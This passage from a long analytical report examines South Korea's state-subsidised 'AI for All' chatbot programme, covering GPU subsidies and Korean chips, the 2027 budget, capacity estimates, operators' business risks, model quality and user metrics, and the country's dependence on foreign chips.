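Chip designers therefore have a customer only if the operators decide to buy or rent their products, and the GPU subsidy gives operators less reason to. Even if a chip from Kakao's partner FuriosaAI produced tokens more cheaply than a B200, Kakao would hesitate to pay for it while the state covered much of the B200's cost. Kim Kyung-man hopes that a growing number of users will create a large market for Korean chips, which becomes more plausible once use exceeds what the state-supplied GPUs can handle.

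Financial News reported that the government wants Korean chips to eventually process a substantial part of the programme's tokens. Baek Jun-ho, chief executive of FuriosaAI, which sells such chips, wants the same. A good first step would be a public trial comparing the cost, speed and reliability of NPUs and GPUs on the same model. Even modest results would help the chip designers more than another statement of support, because other buyers could use the results.

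Model developers would benefit indirectly. If NPUs made inference cheaper, developers could charge less or keep more of each payment. But they would first have to adapt their models to the new chips, and a small company may not want to spend months on this before it knows how much its model will be used.

### A customer to show to foreign buyers

AI buyers like to see that someone else already relies on a product. A developer that had served several million Koreans for a year could show a ministry in Southeast Asia or a bank in the Middle East how often its model failed, how quickly it answered and what it cost to run. AI for All could probably help Upstage and Motif most as a reference customer of this kind, since a few large business contracts could bring in more than all the chat tokens in the worked example.

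The programme's published rules do not include foreign sales or any commitment to help developers with them. 장 reported that people in the industry thought developers would still have to prove separately that state-supported use could lead to competitive services, profits and expansion abroad. They are right, since Koreans might use Kakao's service because it is free and inside KakaoTalk, and a foreign buyer would learn very little about EXAONE from that.

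The quotas also weaken the evidence. An operator has to use some outside Korean models, so its choice of Upstage does not show that Upstage beat OpenAI or Google. SK Telecom and KT, two competing operators, both chose Upstage and Motif over other Korean suppliers, which is slightly stronger evidence. Motif will need that argument more than the other developers will, because a foreign customer can easily find out that Motif lost its place in the government's contest.

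Developers could make the reference much more convincing if operators let them publish results. For example, KT could report how often users accepted an answer from Solar Pro 4 without asking again, and how that compared with other models on similar questions. It would be even better evidence if an operator used Motif 3 more than the quota required, because foreign companies would see that the operator kept choosing the model after meeting its obligation.

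### Should models and services be separate programmes?

장 reported industry worries that funding training and services through two programmes, with some of the same companies in both, would spread limited money and GPUs too thinly. At least during busy hours, B200s that are answering users' questions can't be used to train the next model. The ministry may allow some flexibility, since Lee Jong-geun said operators should be able to use their GPUs to some extent for developing and improving the service as well as for inference.

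An industry source quoted by 장 made a good case for keeping the programmes separate. Training a foundation model takes different engineering from building a product, which needs search, data, payments, customer support and several models that work together. If the government had also asked each model developer to build a national service on such a tight schedule, the developer would have had to move people and chips away from training. A company like Motif could hardly have done both by December.

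Separation also gives developers a second chance. After failing to get into the contest for foundation models, Kakao saw AI for All as a way back into the government's AI projects, according to 서 (2026), in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*. The ministry eliminated NC AI from the contest in January, but the company had joined KT's consortium by October, according to Telecompaper's *KT consortium plans December launch for integrated AI service* (2026). KT plans to use NC AI's model for generating 3D objects. A contest that ranks general-purpose models may overlook a model that is useful for one particular job, but an operator has a reason to find it.

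The main criticism is that lessons from each programme may not reach the other. 장 argued that the records of conversations, agents' actions and the lessons from failures had to be used to develop the next Korean models, or the GPUs and money spent on both programmes would achieve less. 이승현 also wanted developers to use this experience to improve Korean models.

SK Telecom can send lessons from its service straight to its own model team. The other operators may withhold theirs, because helping a supplier improve its model could strengthen a future competitor. Kakao has a close relationship with LG AI Research, but it is also developing Kanana and may prefer to keep its best insights for itself. KT has a similar conflict with Upstage, because both want to sell AI to Korean businesses.

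The rules announced so far do not appear to require operators to share errors or usage data with outside developers. The case for separate programmes is still stronger, because combining them would have overloaded small developers and probably given the public a worse service. But the ministry could ask each operator to give its outside suppliers a monthly report on their models' errors, speed and costs, with personal details removed. It could include this reporting in the annual evaluation, alongside the number of users. The reports would cost far less than another round of training, and would help Upstage and Motif even in a year when token payments were small.

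## Who pays for unlimited free use?

The government and the operators share the cost of AI for All. The government is supplying 512 GPUs in 2026, has requested 250 billion won for 2027 and plans to continue its support until the end of 2030. The operators must cover the rest from their own funds, advertising or paid extras. The GPUs are probably enough for a few million people a day to have short conversations, but not nearly enough for millions of people to use AI agents heavily.

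### What the state supplies

Each operator gets either 256 or 128 Nvidia B200 GPUs, according to Asiae. If the ministry kept to those sizes, one of the three has 256 and the other two have 128 each, the only combination that adds up to 512. The ministry does not seem to have announced which operator got 256.

The 512 chips are a small part of what the state is buying. The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes a plan to spend about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs, mainly for research and training large models.

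The operators also have to invest their own money. Nam (2026) reported in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that each must forecast how many people will use its service and how many questions they will ask, then invest enough to meet that demand. This leaves much of the risk with the companies, because nobody knows how popular the services will be.

From 2027 the state will pay part of the cost of running the services nationwide. Its support ends on 31 December 2030. Asiae describes the support period as five years, but the operators were only due to sign their agreements in September 2026, so it is closer to four and a quarter years. The National Assembly votes on the budget every year, so the amount is not guaranteed.

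### The 2027 budget

The Cabinet approved the request for 250 billion won on 1 September. Gong Jin-ho, the ministry official in charge of AI policy planning, said the money would be enough to lease about 2,000 B200s and serve around 10 million people a day, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The leases would cost about 170 billion won and the payments to the three consortia another 30 billion, leaving about 50 billion for everything else.

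If 10 million people used the services every day, the state would be spending about 2,100 won a month on each of them. A paid chatbot subscription costs more than ten times as much. With only 2 million daily users, the same budget would come to more than 10,000 won a month per user.

The request is less than 3 percent of the ministry's 9.4 trillion won AI budget. The ministry wanted 22 times as much, about 5.6 trillion won, for developing top-level AI models and technology. But 손 (2026), in *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억*, reported that AI for All accounts for more than 80 percent of the 301 billion won citizen participation budget, a smaller part of the national budget through which the public can propose spending. The other 20 projects share the rest.

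The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). It gave the science ministry 81.5 billion won more than the government requested. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026) lists AI for All among the ministry's priorities but gives no separate figure for it. The total for AI stayed at 9.4 trillion won, so the programme most likely got the 250 billion won or close to it.

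#### Criticism in the National Assembly

In the October audit of the ministry, the main dispute about AI for All was over who would pay for its mistakes. Kim Jang-gyeom, the opposition member who raised the basic pension example, told Bae on 23 October that responsibility was unclear because each service combines several companies and models. Kim cited the Assembly's research service, which had found that the state could not easily compensate users itself, and said the name "AI for All" might lead people to expect it to. According to 서 and 안, Bae replied that one operator provides each service, however many models it uses, and promised to clarify how the companies divide responsibility. Compensation is therefore likely to be another cost for the companies.

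Lawmakers at the audit also criticised the wider AI budget. Lee Ju-hee, a member of the president's own party, complained that the government planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, but only 27.4 billion won on safety and trust (이데일리, *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표*, 2026). The safety and trust budget is about a ninth of the request for AI for All alone. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member, questioned a separate 16 trillion won plan to build frontier AI and feared that it would favour particular companies (서, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, 2026).

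The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending for lawmakers, objected more directly to AI for All. It listed the programme as similar to two other state services: a planned platform for public complaints and applications, and the interior ministry's AI Citizen Secretary. It also thought the programme's public-service agent closely resembled what a new unit inside the science ministry was developing. The opposition cited this overlap in demanding that the Assembly cancel the unit's entire 6.77 billion won budget, 서 reported in November, but it did not demand the same for AI for All.

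The Budget Office has a point, because the public does not need several agents that all apply for the same benefit. But some of the work could serve more than one project. For example, if the interior ministry builds a secure connection to the benefits system, all three operators could use it.

### How many people could the GPUs serve?

Nam's article, published in The Korea Times in July, estimated that 256 GPUs could serve 18.4 million people a day. The calculation works like this:

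1. According to Nvidia's own benchmark, one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second when it runs Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters.
2. If each user receives an answer at 50 tokens a second, one GPU can answer 200 people at once. The 256 GPUs can answer about 51,000.
3. Each person asks four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens, so each uses 2,000 tokens a day.
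4. Demand at the busiest moment is six times the daily average. To cope with that moment, the GPUs can run at only a sixth of their full speed on average. They then produce about 36.9 billion tokens a day.
5. Dividing 36.9 billion by 2,000 gives 18.4 million people.

When Nam wrote, it looked as if there might be two operators with 256 GPUs each. On the same assumptions, all 512 GPUs could serve about 102,000 people at once and 36.9 million a day. That is around 70 percent of the population and far more than the operators hope for in their first year.

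The assumptions are generous, though. Nam warned that the estimate holds only if the operators use light, highly optimised models, user numbers do not jump suddenly, and questions stay short and simple.

#### A larger model

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.3. It is too big for one B200's memory, so several GPUs have to work together on each answer. If speed fell in proportion to size, each GPU would produce about 1,000 tokens a second instead of 10,000, and the 512 GPUs could serve 3.7 million people a day.

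The real drop is probably smaller, because many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them much faster than their size suggests. The table therefore includes a middle case of 2,500 tokens a second. Both lower speeds are illustrations, not measurements of a Korean model.

#### Heavier use

An agent that fills in forms and checks documents could easily use 50,000 tokens a day for one person, 25 times as many as in Nam's example. The same GPUs could then serve only one twenty-fifth as many people.

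| Tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per user per day | Daily users, 512 GPUs (2026) | Daily users, 2,000 GPUs (2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 36.9 million | 144 million |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 9.2 million | 36 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3.7 million | 14.4 million |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 million | 5.8 million |
| 2,500 | 50,000 | 0.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.15 million | 0.6 million |

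Even the slowest model could handle short chats for more people in 2027 than the ministry is planning for. But 2,000 GPUs would not be enough to run agents for 10 million people, even with the fastest model. That would take about 3,500 GPUs, which would cost roughly 295 billion won a year if the lease price stayed the same. A model running at 2,500 tokens a second would need about 14,000 GPUs, at 1.2 trillion won a year.

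The calculation also counts only the text a model writes. The model must process everything said so far each time it answers, so each answer takes more computation as the conversation grows. Nam expected this to matter for AI for All because many of its users will be new to AI, and longer conversations can raise costs considerably.

Nam also feared that free, unlimited access would attract heavy users who now pay for foreign services. Even a small share of such users could greatly increase the cost. If 10 million people used the services each day and 1 percent of them ran automated jobs that used a million tokens each, those 100,000 people would use 100 billion tokens a day, about five times as much as everyone else combined. The operators will probably have to treat such jobs as an advanced function, which they can charge for, or find another way to slow them down.

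#### The ministry's own estimate

Gong's figures imply that each GPU can serve 5,000 people a day, compared with 72,000 in Nam's calculation. Gong did not explain the difference, but the ministry's number is consistent with a large, slow model and about 2,900 tokens per person, or with a faster model and heavier use. It is much better for planning than an estimate based on a 70-billion-parameter model, and by that number the word "sufficient" is reasonable for ordinary chat.

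At 5,000 people per GPU, the 512 GPUs available this year could serve about 2.6 million people a day. The operators' first targets total as many as 15 million monthly users. If the average monthly user opened the service one day in five, there would be 3 million users a day, slightly more than the state's GPUs could handle. An operator with only 128 GPUs could serve 640,000 people a day with them, so if it reached 5 million monthly users, or 1 million a day at the same rate, it would have to find more chips itself.

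Many people will try the services out of curiosity when they launch on 15 December, and some will never return. Answers may well be slow in the first week, even if there are enough GPUs to meet demand in January.

### What the operators gain and what they risk

AI for All gives the operators more than GPUs. SK Telecom could win back some of the users its A.dot chatbot has lost. Kakao can give people another reason to stay in KakaoTalk, and KT can bring more visitors to the Daum portal and its television service. The operators can also use conversations to improve their AI, within the limits of privacy law.

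Revenue is less certain. The rules allow advertising and paid extras, and operators could also earn commissions on bookings and purchases, because the consortia include banks, card companies and shops. According to 안, Bae told the operators at the September kickoff that the programme would struggle unless they created business models that did not already exist.

The ministry's figures give a rough idea of how much an operator would need to earn without a subsidy. At 85 million won a year for a GPU that serves 5,000 people a day, the chips cost 17,000 won a year for each daily user, or about 47 won a day. The operator would also have to pay for staff, search, customer support and compensation.

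If an advertisement earned 5 won per view, each user would have to see more than nine a day to cover the cost of the chips. That is a lot for a chatbot, and people may not welcome advertisements next to questions about their debts or health. If an operator instead sold extra features for 10,000 won a month, about one in seven daily users would have to buy them to cover the same cost.

One in seven is possible, since some surveys in 2026 found that a quarter or more of people already paid for AI. However, most of them were probably paying foreign companies. The government also wants the free version to be nearly as good as a paid one, which would give people less reason to buy extras.

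An operator could lose money whether its service fails or succeeds. If few people use it, the ministry may replace the operator, which will already have spent money on the service. If many people use it, computing costs rise with every answer, while the subsidy depends on a budget the Assembly set months earlier. An ordinary business could limit free use, but AI for All doesn't allow this for the essential functions.

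If subsidies fall short, the easiest way to save money would be to send more questions to a small model. Nam described this dilemma using two SK Telecom models, the earlier A.X K1, with 500 billion parameters, and a light model with 7 billion. The small model answers faster and needs fewer GPUs, but may struggle with difficult questions or public services. Users would still have unlimited access, but the chatbot would be worse, and many would not know why. An operator could also answer more slowly at busy times, or classify more new features as advanced and charge for them.

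The subsidy may matter less even before it ends in 2030. Chips and models have become more efficient every year, so a short answer should cost much less by then. But people will probably also use agents for more tasks, so the total bill could still rise. The operators would be in the best position if they used the subsidised years to build paid services around the free chatbot, though none has yet shown that Koreans will buy them.

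### Why Naver stayed out

Naver stayed out, although its own foundation model and huge platform made it look like an obvious operator. It cited its existing AI business, and Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that had been weighing a bid, gave the same reason, according to Asiae.

The reported reason was concern about low returns. Nam also noted in August that Naver already offers free AI on its own platforms. In Nam's interpretation, Naver had become cautious after losing its place in the government's model contest in January, because another setback would add to doubts about its AI.

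The reported concern about returns is the most convincing of these explanations. Naver already reaches most of the people an operator would want to attract. Joining would have required it to draw at least 30 percent of its new service's output from competitors' models and to pay for the computing that the state's GPUs did not cover. It could offer a free assistant in its own search and shopping services without accepting either condition or promising unlimited use.

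Kakao has a similar reach and made the opposite choice, but it had more to gain because it wanted a way back into the government's AI projects. Naver still works with the state elsewhere. It provides the AI Citizen Secretary with Kakao and the interior ministry, and Naver Cloud is one of three companies hosting the 13,000 GPUs. The terms of AI for All therefore explain Naver's absence better than a general refusal to work with the government does.

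### Could the free service hurt Korean companies that sell AI?

Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, warned in December that the government could take business from private companies if it developed public chatbots and AI services for citizens itself. Ko wanted public bodies to buy commercial Korean services instead, so that start-ups could show other customers a record of sales, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

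Ko was talking about services that the state builds. The science ministry's new development unit fits that description well. It had trouble hiring and expected to fill only seven of 26 specialist posts. AI for All is closer to what Ko recommends, because companies build and own the services and the state pays part of the cost. But the state has chosen three groups to support, and every other Korean company that wants to sell a chatbot to the public must now compete with them.

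ESTsoft bid for the programme and lost, so it could have to compete with three free services that run partly on state GPUs. Wrtn, one of the two Korean services among the country's ten most used AI apps in September, was not in any of the consortia Asiae listed. A company outside the programme can't match an unlimited free offer for long unless it has a lot of money from investors or another business.

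The immediate damage is likely to be small, because few Koreans seem to use Korean chatbots outside the programme, let alone pay for them. Foreign companies have most of the subscribers and therefore the most revenue to lose. The greater danger is to companies that do not exist yet, because an investor may refuse to back a new Korean assistant for consumers if three subsidised ones will be available until at least the end of 2030. In July, 장 already saw the programme shifting competition in Korean AI towards services. In November, the news agency Newspim made fair competition one of the themes of a series that opened with 정's *무료 AI 2500억원, 한국 경제에 무엇을 남길까* (2026).

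Companies with a specialised product face less risk, because a general chatbot cannot easily replace software for a law firm or a factory. A firm that makes a good agent for tax returns might also reach many more customers through KakaoTalk than it could alone. But the operators decide which firms get that opportunity, and they may favour members of their own consortium or build a similar agent themselves.

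The ministry does not appear to have directly answered the complaint about undercutting. Its rules partly address the complaint by promising free use only for essential functions, which leaves a market for specialised ones. Bae's demand for new kinds of services also partly addresses it, but neither helps a company whose main product is a general chatbot.

President Lee's coupon idea could help such a company, but only if people could spend the coupons on any qualifying Korean service. Lee spoke of competition among the operators, which would still exclude other companies. The coupons would also be small if the government gave one to everybody, since 250 billion won divided among 51 million people is about 4,900 won each for the year.

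## Will Koreans choose the Korean service?

Millions of Koreans will probably try AI for All in its first weeks, but most ChatGPT users will probably keep using ChatGPT as well. Two of the three operators have said that foreign models are still ahead. All three are counting on familiar channels, local data and links to public services to compensate, but only part of this will be ready on 15 December. The programme therefore has a better chance of reaching people who have never used AI than of drawing people away from foreign services.

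### How good are the Korean models?

Bae told the Cabinet on 1 December that AI for All had reached 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign AI. 송's report of the meeting does not name a test, rival product or type of task, so the figure is almost impossible to check. It could mean that the Korean services scored 90 where ChatGPT scored 100, or that testers liked their answers nearly as much as ChatGPT's.

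The difference matters most for agents. An agent has to plan, search, use other software and then act, so small errors accumulate, as Yoo Kyung-sang, who runs SK Telecom's AI division, explained in a column covered by 안 (2026), in *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*. If each step succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finishing the whole task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

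| Success rate per step | Task with 1 step | Task with 5 steps | Task with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

These rates are illustrative, and a good agent can notice some of its mistakes and try again. But two models with success rates of 99 and 90 percent might seem similar in conversation, while the first would finish nine out of ten long tasks and the second about one in three. Yoo Kyung-sang wants the government to judge AI for All by the number of tasks it completes, which would be a much better measure than the number of conversations.

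The companies have been more modest than the minister. At the September kickoff, Kakao vice president Kim Se-woong said it would be hard to beat American companies' AI on performance right away, Han and Shin reported. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jeong Jae-heon, told the same meeting that Korean models still trailed foreign ones but were good enough for people to use without inconvenience, according to iNews24. Companies rarely volunteer that a competitor is ahead, so these admissions are more convincing than the 90 percent figure. Jeong's assurance that Korean models are good enough is less convincing, because any operator would say that of its own product.

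SK Telecom has also compared the Korean models A.X K2, Solar, Motif and EXAONE on ordinary conversation, longer exchanges, reasoning and carrying out tasks. The company's Kim Ji-hoon said that each model did a few things well but not everything, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"*. SK Telecom might therefore use one model to write a job application and another for everyday chat. It planned to see first how far it could get with Korean models alone.

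Users' experience will depend partly on the routing software. In KT's service, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 handles complex documents and reasoning, while the smaller Solar Mini 4 identifies what a person is asking for. If the small model misclassifies a hard question as easy, the person may get a poor answer even though a better model was available. Scores for individual models are of little help in predicting such errors, and Motif 3's elimination from the contest had already shown how far benchmark scores and usefulness can differ.

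In August, 200 members of the public tested the contest's state-funded models. ZDNet Korea reported that people welcomed the project's aim and the chance to try Korean AI before its commercial release. Safety was still a problem, and so was giving people a reason to use the models. The second problem is more worrying for AI for All, because people can approve of a national AI and keep using ChatGPT.

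A fair comparison would use the same questions, in Korean, for the three finished services and the free and paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. It would report results for everyday Korean, current local information and completed tasks separately, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still misread a Korean pension rule, and an average over all subjects would hide that.

### What the closed test covered

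The testers in the closed test that began on 16 October were insiders. 유 reported that the first participants would be staff of the consortium companies and public bodies. On 1 December, two weeks before the launch, 송 still described the testers as people connected with the services. KT had planned to add more people and tasks in November. The operators do not appear to have published how many people took part, how often tasks succeeded or which faults they found.

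Insiders can find security holes and crashes, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a 70-year-old who has never used a chatbot can get an answer, because they know what the product is supposed to do and have a reason to be patient with it. President Lee told the Cabinet that he would like citizens to test and help build AI for All, much as fans helped build the pop group BTS, but in practice the public will have to do that after the launch.

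The first round mostly tested question answering. SK Telecom planned to start with a chatbot connected to search, and Kakao with a basic chatbot, according to *국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선* (김, 2026). At a briefing on 7 October, described in *"여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥* (안, 2026), KT said testers could ask about the weather, shares, cars, property and government policies. If they asked about a benefit, the service would explain who qualified and link to the relevant page on a site such as Government24, the state's portal for public services.

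At the same briefing, Lee Kyung-nam, who runs search at Daum, said the AI might misunderstand someone and make a booking they did not want. KT's partners had not yet agreed how much authority the agent should have over the final step, and the test was supposed to help them decide. SK Telecom was considering asking users to consent again before a booking or payment, with a separate identity check for payments.

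KT also decided to keep most personal details out of the early service. The chatbot would show people a form and explain how to complete it, but would avoid entering identifying details. This is a sensible precaution for a new service, but it removes much of the convenience, since people who struggle with benefit forms still have to fill them in.

AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) describes a chatbot that will help with government services, including taxation. At launch, that help may often be an explanation and a link, which ChatGPT can already provide. But a Korean service with official data should make fewer mistakes about Korean rules.

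### KakaoTalk and the telephone

Kakao has the easiest route to a large audience. Its target of 5 million monthly users by the end of December is only about a tenth of KakaoTalk's users, who will not have to install anything. They will talk to a character called Boksimi. Kakao is also considering messaging people who find a public service but do not finish applying for it. These reminders could be valuable because they give people a specific reason to return to the service.

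SK Telecom's main advantage is offering its service by telephone. It had about 22.5 million mobile lines in June, according to *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산* (서, 2026), and it is preparing to let other carriers' customers call the service too. Kakao and LG Uplus plan a simple telephone version of their own. People who find apps difficult can ask questions aloud over the phone, so this is the most promising way to reach older people who do not use AI.

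Telephone access has a drawback for the same group, because callers can't see where an answer came from, as they might on a screen. They have to trust the answer or write it down. People who have never used AI are probably the least likely to suspect that a confident answer about their pension is wrong. Texting callers the official source after each call would help.

SK Telecom's agent will also make phone calls. In a prototype built with the medical app Goodoc, a user finds a clinic that is open at night, and the AI calls it to ask how many people are waiting. It could also ask a restaurant what it charges customers who bring their own wine. Financial News's *"AI for All" to Be Built by SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT* (2026) reports that call assistance will cover shops and public offices whose systems do not connect to other software. A better language model alone could not supply the answers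 to such questions, because nobody has put them online.

### Local data and public services

KT's consortium makes a similar argument about data. Lee Jin-hyung of KT said general search and conversation would not be enough to win back people used to ChatGPT. Lee Geon-soo, Daum's chief executive, said that foreign AI often gives wrong answers about shopping, restaurants and rental homes, and that even Google does not have all the live data held by the price-comparison site Danawa, the fashion shop Musinsa and the property platform Zigbang.

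KT's service will use retrieval-augmented generation, which means it will search a database and give the results to the model to answer from. A weaker model with today's property listings can easily give better answers about property than a stronger model without them. This advantage may not last, because foreign chatbots can also search the web, and Korean data companies might one day sell foreign companies access to their data.

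The operators are better protected from foreign competition in public services. Kim Se-woong expects AI for All to do things that foreign AI cannot if the government connects enough financial, health care and administrative data. Kim Ji-hoon said that connections to government systems mattered more than how much information an operator held. Both are right about the opportunity, but these connections depend on ministries that neither company controls. SK Telecom was still discussing them with the interior and welfare ministries in September. People who try the chatbot in December and find only links may not return when the agent is finished a year later.

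### Unlimited use and rewards

Unlimited use should appeal most to people who use AI heavily but do not pay for it, such as students who keep reaching ChatGPT's free limit. Someone who asks two questions a day gains nothing from it, and a subscriber has already bought a higher limit.

The free service would appeal to subscribers because it would save them money. Someone who pays 30,000 won a month for help polishing emails might accept slightly worse answers for free, but a programmer who depends on the best available model probably would not. Subscribers may also have years of saved conversations and know which requests work, and they would lose some of that by switching.

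이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reported that the government was considering vouchers and the president's proposed data dividend, partly to win users. 최 expected officials to discuss charging a subscription and returning at least as much in local currency, which people can spend in their area. A fee would put off some first-time users even if they later got it back, because they would have to enter payment details before knowing whether they liked the service.

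Rewards for heavy use would lead some people to ask questions they did not care about, or to have a program ask them all day. The operators would pay for the extra computing, and the ministry could no longer tell whether high use meant people found the services useful. Rewarding people who report genuine errors would be cheaper and improve the models more.

### New services or familiar apps?

The industry source who told 장 in July that it might work better to put Korean models into popular apps was largely right, because people are more likely to use an assistant that appears when they need it than one they have to remember. The operators have moved in that direction. KT's "Ieum Inside", for example, will let people call up the AI from partners' sites, so someone looking at window air conditioners on Danawa could describe the room and compare products that are on sale.

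The government still wanted a distinct national service, which has made it less convenient for users. In September, officials expected people to sign up separately for each of the three services. KT's service will start with a Daum login, and a single login for its partners' services is not due until the first half of 2027. Until then, someone who finds a flat with the AI may have to log in again to follow up.

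A new app can still succeed quickly if it does something people want. Pickle, an AI agent from a Korean start-up based in Silicon Valley, arranges transport, books restaurants and telephones customer service centres. It gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days and reached first place among free apps in Apple's Korean store, according to *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026). Nam attributes much of its popularity to the telephone calls, which is encouraging for SK Telecom's plan, although SK Telecom will not be the first to offer them.

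Kakao and SK Telecom each aim to have more than 12 times as many monthly users as Pickle by the end of December, a target that only companies with a huge existing audience could hope to reach.

Service providers have begun to restrict AI agents because they worry about identity checks, personal data and who is responsible for mistakes. AI for All could have an important advantage because a ministry can authorise an agent to use its systems, while an independent app may be blocked. The plan for booking KTX trains in 2027 depends on such authorisation. This would help the Korean services keep users even if a competitor had a better model, though it would be unfair to a start-up that could do the job equally safely.

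### Why the first user numbers may mislead

이 reported in July that the industry thinks a new service effectively succeeds or fails within a week of launch. The ministry will judge the operators mainly by user numbers, so they have a strong incentive to attract as many users as possible in December.

SK Telecom could reach its target of 5 million users on the first day without attracting anyone new, if it keeps counting users the way it does now. It plans to turn its existing A.dot service into A.dot All, and says A.dot has 10 million monthly users. The app trackers count only about 1.1 million, probably because SK Telecom includes people who use A.dot-branded telephone features.

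In a survey by SK Telecom, more than eight in ten of 1,064 subscribers said they intended to use its AI for All service, according to 홍 (2026), in *SKT '모두의AI' 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향"*. This result is also less encouraging than it looks, because the respondents were the company's own customers and saying yes to a free product required no commitment. Applied to all of SK Telecom's mobile lines, the same share would be about 18 million people, yet the company is aiming for only 10 million users in 2027. The survey is more useful as a guide to what respondents said they wanted, which was accuracy, quality and good connections to other services.

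Kim Ji-hoon proposed two better measures in September. One is how often the AI completes what a person asked it to do. The other is whether people come back, since getting someone to return within a week is much harder than getting them to try a service once. If 5 million people open Kakao's chatbot in December and 4 million never use it again, the monthly total won't show the drop until January. The ministry should ask all three operators to publish both measures before it divides up GPUs in the spring.

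### First-time users or former ChatGPT users?

Attracting first-time users would make access to AI more equal but would barely reduce Korea's current dependence on American AI. If 3 million people who have never used AI started using Boksimi, the Korean share of the market would rise, but just as many people would rely on ChatGPT as before.

People who learn to use AI through KakaoTalk may stay there as their needs grow, especially once it holds their bookings and benefit applications. Or they may find AI useful and move to ChatGPT for harder work, in which case AI for All would have taught future OpenAI customers to use AI. The quality of the Korean models matters most when people start wanting AI for that harder work.

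Drawing people away from foreign services would reduce dependence directly, but people who start using a Korean service may not stop using ChatGPT. Many Koreans already use more than one AI app. WiseApp's user counts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in September add up to about 38.6 million, but only 30.75 million people used any of the ten largest AI apps. Koreans will most likely add a Korean service for local searches and public benefits, and keep ChatGPT for study or work.

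If Koreans used both Korean and American chatbots, they would be better prepared to lose access to the American ones, because they would already know what the Korean chatbot did well. But they would still rely on American AI almost as much in everyday life.

SK Telecom is the only operator that will replace foreign AI directly. When it introduces the new service, it will close the A.dot chatbot, which runs on foreign models. Some users will accept the Korean replacement, but others may have come for the foreign models and will go to ChatGPT or Gemini.

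AI for All could reach 10 million monthly users by mid-2027, but it is unlikely to have cut the number of ChatGPT users in Korea by even a tenth by then. ChatGPT's Korean audience was still growing in September, and the agent that might persuade people to leave ChatGPT will not be complete until late 2027.

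## Would Korea still depend on foreign chips, code and partners?

Korea would still depend on other countries, above all for chips. AI for All will start on Nvidia GPUs, and Korean NPUs have only a small or uncertain part in it so far. But Korean companies control the main models, the services and the users' data. If Washington blocked American models again, as it did in June, the three services could keep answering most questions. A long ban on chip sales would be much more serious, because the services could not grow and Korean developers would struggle to train better models.

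### Who controls each layer

An AI service needs chips, data centres to house them, cloud software to distribute the work, models, an application and data. Korea's position is weakest in chips and generally gets stronger further down the list.

| Layer | Who controls it in AI for All | What Korea still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, with some Rebellions NPUs at KT | New GPUs, and equipment and materials for making chips |
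| Data centres | Mostly Korean companies | Servers and spare parts |
| Cloud software | Korean companies, building on Nvidia's software and open-source tools | Updates and security fixes |
| Models | Six Korean developers | Foreign models for a few difficult functions |
| Application | The operators, and the government for public services | Apple's and Google's phone software and app stores |
| Data | The operators, under Korean law | Nothing, unless an operator sends questions to a foreign model |

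### Nvidia's chips and the Korean alternatives

The state is giving the operators Nvidia B200s and leaving them to arrange any NPUs themselves. Its wider stock of chips is also foreign. NIPA will allocate 16,832 GPUs in 2027 for training models, national AI projects and research, according to *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* (최, 2026). All four types on its list come from Nvidia. Ahn Kwang-seop points out that Korea neither designs nor makes any of the 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia promised the country in October 2025.

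KT has gone furthest with Korean chips. In October it said that a cluster of Rebellions NPUs would help run its service (박, 2026, *"말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT '모두의 AI' 12월 출격*). 박 gives no figure for how much of the work the NPUs will do, so they could handle most short questions or be used only in a trial.

SK Telecom has more experience with NPUs, but in other products. It uses Rebellions chips to summarise phone calls, produce speech, help its customer service centre and detect scam messages. Together these services handle about 14 million tasks and more than 4 billion tokens a day, according to *리벨리온 AI칩, SKT 서비스 4곳에 확대…하루 1400만건 처리* (권, 2026). If 10 million people each used 2,000 tokens a day on AI for All, they would use 20 billion, about five times what these chips now process. This comparison overstates the NPUs' capacity, because detecting a scam message takes a much smaller model than A.X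 K2.

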